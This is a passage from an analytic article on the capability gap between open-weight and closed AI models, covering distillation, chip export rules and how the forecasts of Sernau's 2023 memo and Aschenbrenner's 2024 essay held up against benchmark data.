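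Restrictions on distillation could show how much these developers depend on it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and closed labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six. But the American government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much is due to losing access to closed models and how much to losing chips.

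### Two forecasts

Luke Sernau was right in his leaked 2023 Google memo that closed labs couldn't keep an ability to themselves for long. In Cloutier and colleagues' study, open developers matched the first model of each era within about a year and a half.

But Sernau expected it to happen much faster. Llama 2 70B came out three months after he wrote the memo, and Cloutier and colleagues give it 39.9 points, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another year passed before an open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-4o. Sernau also doubted that people would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. But Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, so many customers thought the closed models were worth paying for.

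He was also wrong about who would catch up. He was impressed by people who cheaply fine-tuned the leaked LLaMA weights, but companies that could afford to train large models from scratch made most of the later gains. One of his examples, Vicuna, was a version of LLaMA that university researchers had trained on conversations between users and ChatGPT, so some of the fast open progress he described was distillation from a closed model.

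Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast the opposite in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In a passage quoted in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, he predicted "far more divergence ahead" within a couple of years, including between open and closed models. He reasoned that the leading labs were making nearly all the important discoveries and had stopped publishing them.

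The essay that quotes him argued in 2025 that the gap seemed to be closing instead. Later measurements support neither view strongly. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four and its average gap from 7 points to 8, increases too small to count as "far more divergence". The data fit his view better if the comparison starts in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was only about two points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that was an unusually good month for open models. The private benchmarks also give his view some support, since open models fell further behind on them after R1.

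Aschenbrenner was largely right that labs would publish less, but he seems to have underestimated how much others could learn from hints, former employees and the closed models themselves. He also expected the gap in AI capabilities between countries to widen. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading American closed models and about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model.
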